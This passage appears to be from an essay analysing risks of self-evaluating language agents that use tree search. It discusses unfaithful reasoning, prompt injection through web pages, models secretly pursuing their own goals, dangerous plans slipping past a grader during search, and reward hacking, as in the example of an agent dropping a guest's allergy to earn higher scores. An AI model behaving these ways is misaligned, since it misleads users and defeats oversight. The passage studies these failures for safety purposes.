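But the stated reason may not be the real cause of the score. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the prompt hinted at a particular answer, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is little cause for worry, because language agents would not receive biased prompts and because GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts on it.

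The first of these reasons is weak in a tree search. In LATS, the evaluator's input includes the proposer's thoughts, such as a remark that an item "seems good to buy", so every plan comes with something much like a hint. The second reason rests on an informal test with a 2023 model, and the test did not involve judging plans.

Web agents have a further problem, because strangers write many of the pages that the evaluator reads. A product description could claim to meet every requirement, or contain instructions aimed at the model. A reader commenting on an online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* pointed out that earlier work had taken attacks on the underlying model seriously and proposed demanding defences. The reader asked whether language agents could do without such defences.

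#### What if the model has goals of its own?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether an advanced model might write plans that secretly serve its own goals. They think this is unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and partly because any long-term scheme would have to appear in the agent's readable memory.

LATS doesn't fit the first of these assumptions. Its reflection prompt for WebShop describes the model as an advanced reasoning agent with access to a shopping website, and includes the record of its last attempt. This doesn't show that the model has hidden goals, but it removes one reason to be confident that it has none. The second assumption fits LATS better, because the agent stores its attempts and reflections as text.

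As an extra precaution, the philosophers suggest having a model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger. If a plan failed, the program would stop the agent from acting, and people would investigate the model behind it.

Stopping after a failure is important. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 2% of dangerous plans. If a tree search pruned each rejected plan and tried another, the chance that at least one of 50 dangerous plans got through would be 64%. A grader that is fairly good at checking one finished plan can therefore be a poor filter inside a search. The philosophers also mention requiring ten copies of the model to agree on a plan, but copies of one model are likely to share many of its mistakes.

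### What if approval is the intended goal?

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed making someone's judgement the target on purpose. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the idea with an agent called Arthur and a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = the action a with the highest E[Hugh's rating of a].

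The argument for this design starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. An agent that pursues an outcome will pursue it just as hard when it is badly specified. Suppose instead that an agent, Arthur, considers only how its overseer, Hugh, would rate the next action. If Hugh would object to Arthur deleting a backup, Arthur has a reason not to do it, even if nobody thought to forbid it. If Hugh fails to see the merit of a clever action, Arthur is less useful, but Hugh can notice this and change the arrangement.

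Arthur is still maximising a rating, so the argument about fooling the evaluator applies to him too. The problem is more serious when each action is larger. Choosing between a few buttons leaves Arthur little room to find an action that looks good to Hugh but isn't, while writing several paragraphs leaves him much more. In WebShop, most actions are clicks, but in LATS's programming tasks each action is a whole program, and in the creative writing task the model votes on entire passages.

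Self-evaluation also differs from Christiano's proposal in whose approval counts. Arthur estimates Hugh's approval, so Hugh can correct an estimate by giving his actual rating. In Tree of Thoughts, the evaluator's ratings reflect the model's own judgement of what is promising. A prompt could instead ask the model to predict how a particular user would rate the plan, and the developer could then compare the predictions with that user's ratings.

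#### Judging one step at a time

A recent training method called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") develops a similar idea. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses it in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA trains an agent to choose, at each step, the action that a person would judge to be generally good. The person may consider long-term consequences, but the agent optimises only one step ahead. The aim is to prevent the agent from learning multi-step strategies that exploit a flaw in its reward.

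Backpropagation in tree search can favour such strategies. Suppose an agent is planning a dinner, and one guest has a nut allergy. In one branch, the agent summarises the requirements in an early step and leaves out the allergy. If the evaluator relies on the summary, the menus in that branch will seem to have fewer problems and get higher scores. Backpropagation then raises the value of the step that left out the allergy. An evaluator that compared this step with the original request, and ignored the later scores, might have rejected it.

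MONA is a training method, so using it in tree search would extend the idea. A search that never passed scores back up the tree could not correct an early misjudgement. This would matter a lot on HotPotQA, where the scores passed back include real results. It would matter less for an agent with no goal test, because the later scores are only further judgements from the same model.

### Which goal governs the agent's behaviour?

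The user's goal, the criterion the evaluator applies and the proposer's tendencies can all differ. Suppose a user asks for a balanced one-page brief on whether to close the high street to cars, and wants each argument weighted by its evidence. The evaluator scores a brief as balanced if it makes an equal number of points on each side. The proposer usually writes in favour of closing the street.

| Kind of draft | Share of the proposer's drafts | Evaluator's score | Does it meet the user's goal? |
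|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 10% | 0.6 | Yes |
| Lists equal numbers of points | 30% | 0.9 | No |
| Argues for closure | 60% | 0.3 | No |

If the agent writes several drafts independently and returns the one with the highest score, the chances of each result are as follows:

| Drafts compared | Weighs the evidence | Lists equal numbers | Argues for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
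| 5 | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

As the search grows from one draft to 20, the evaluator's interpretation of the goal replaces the proposer's habits as the main influence on the result. The user's actual goal has little effect at either budget, although it appears in every prompt. The user may well think that the agent has improved, because the larger search removes the proposer's one-sidedness.

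Now suppose the developer rewrites the evaluator's prompt to say that balance means weighing the evidence, which swaps the scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The chance of a brief that meets the user's goal rises to 41% with five drafts and 88% with 20. More search now helps the user because the right kind of draft gets the highest score. But no evaluator can choose a well-weighed brief if the proposer never writes one.

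An independent test would help only if it covered the disputed part of the goal. A program could check that the brief fits on one page, but all three kinds of draft might pass. Reading the winning brief might not reveal the problem either, because two lists of equal length look balanced. The developer would be more likely to spot it by having the evaluator score one draft of each kind before the search and checking which scores highest.
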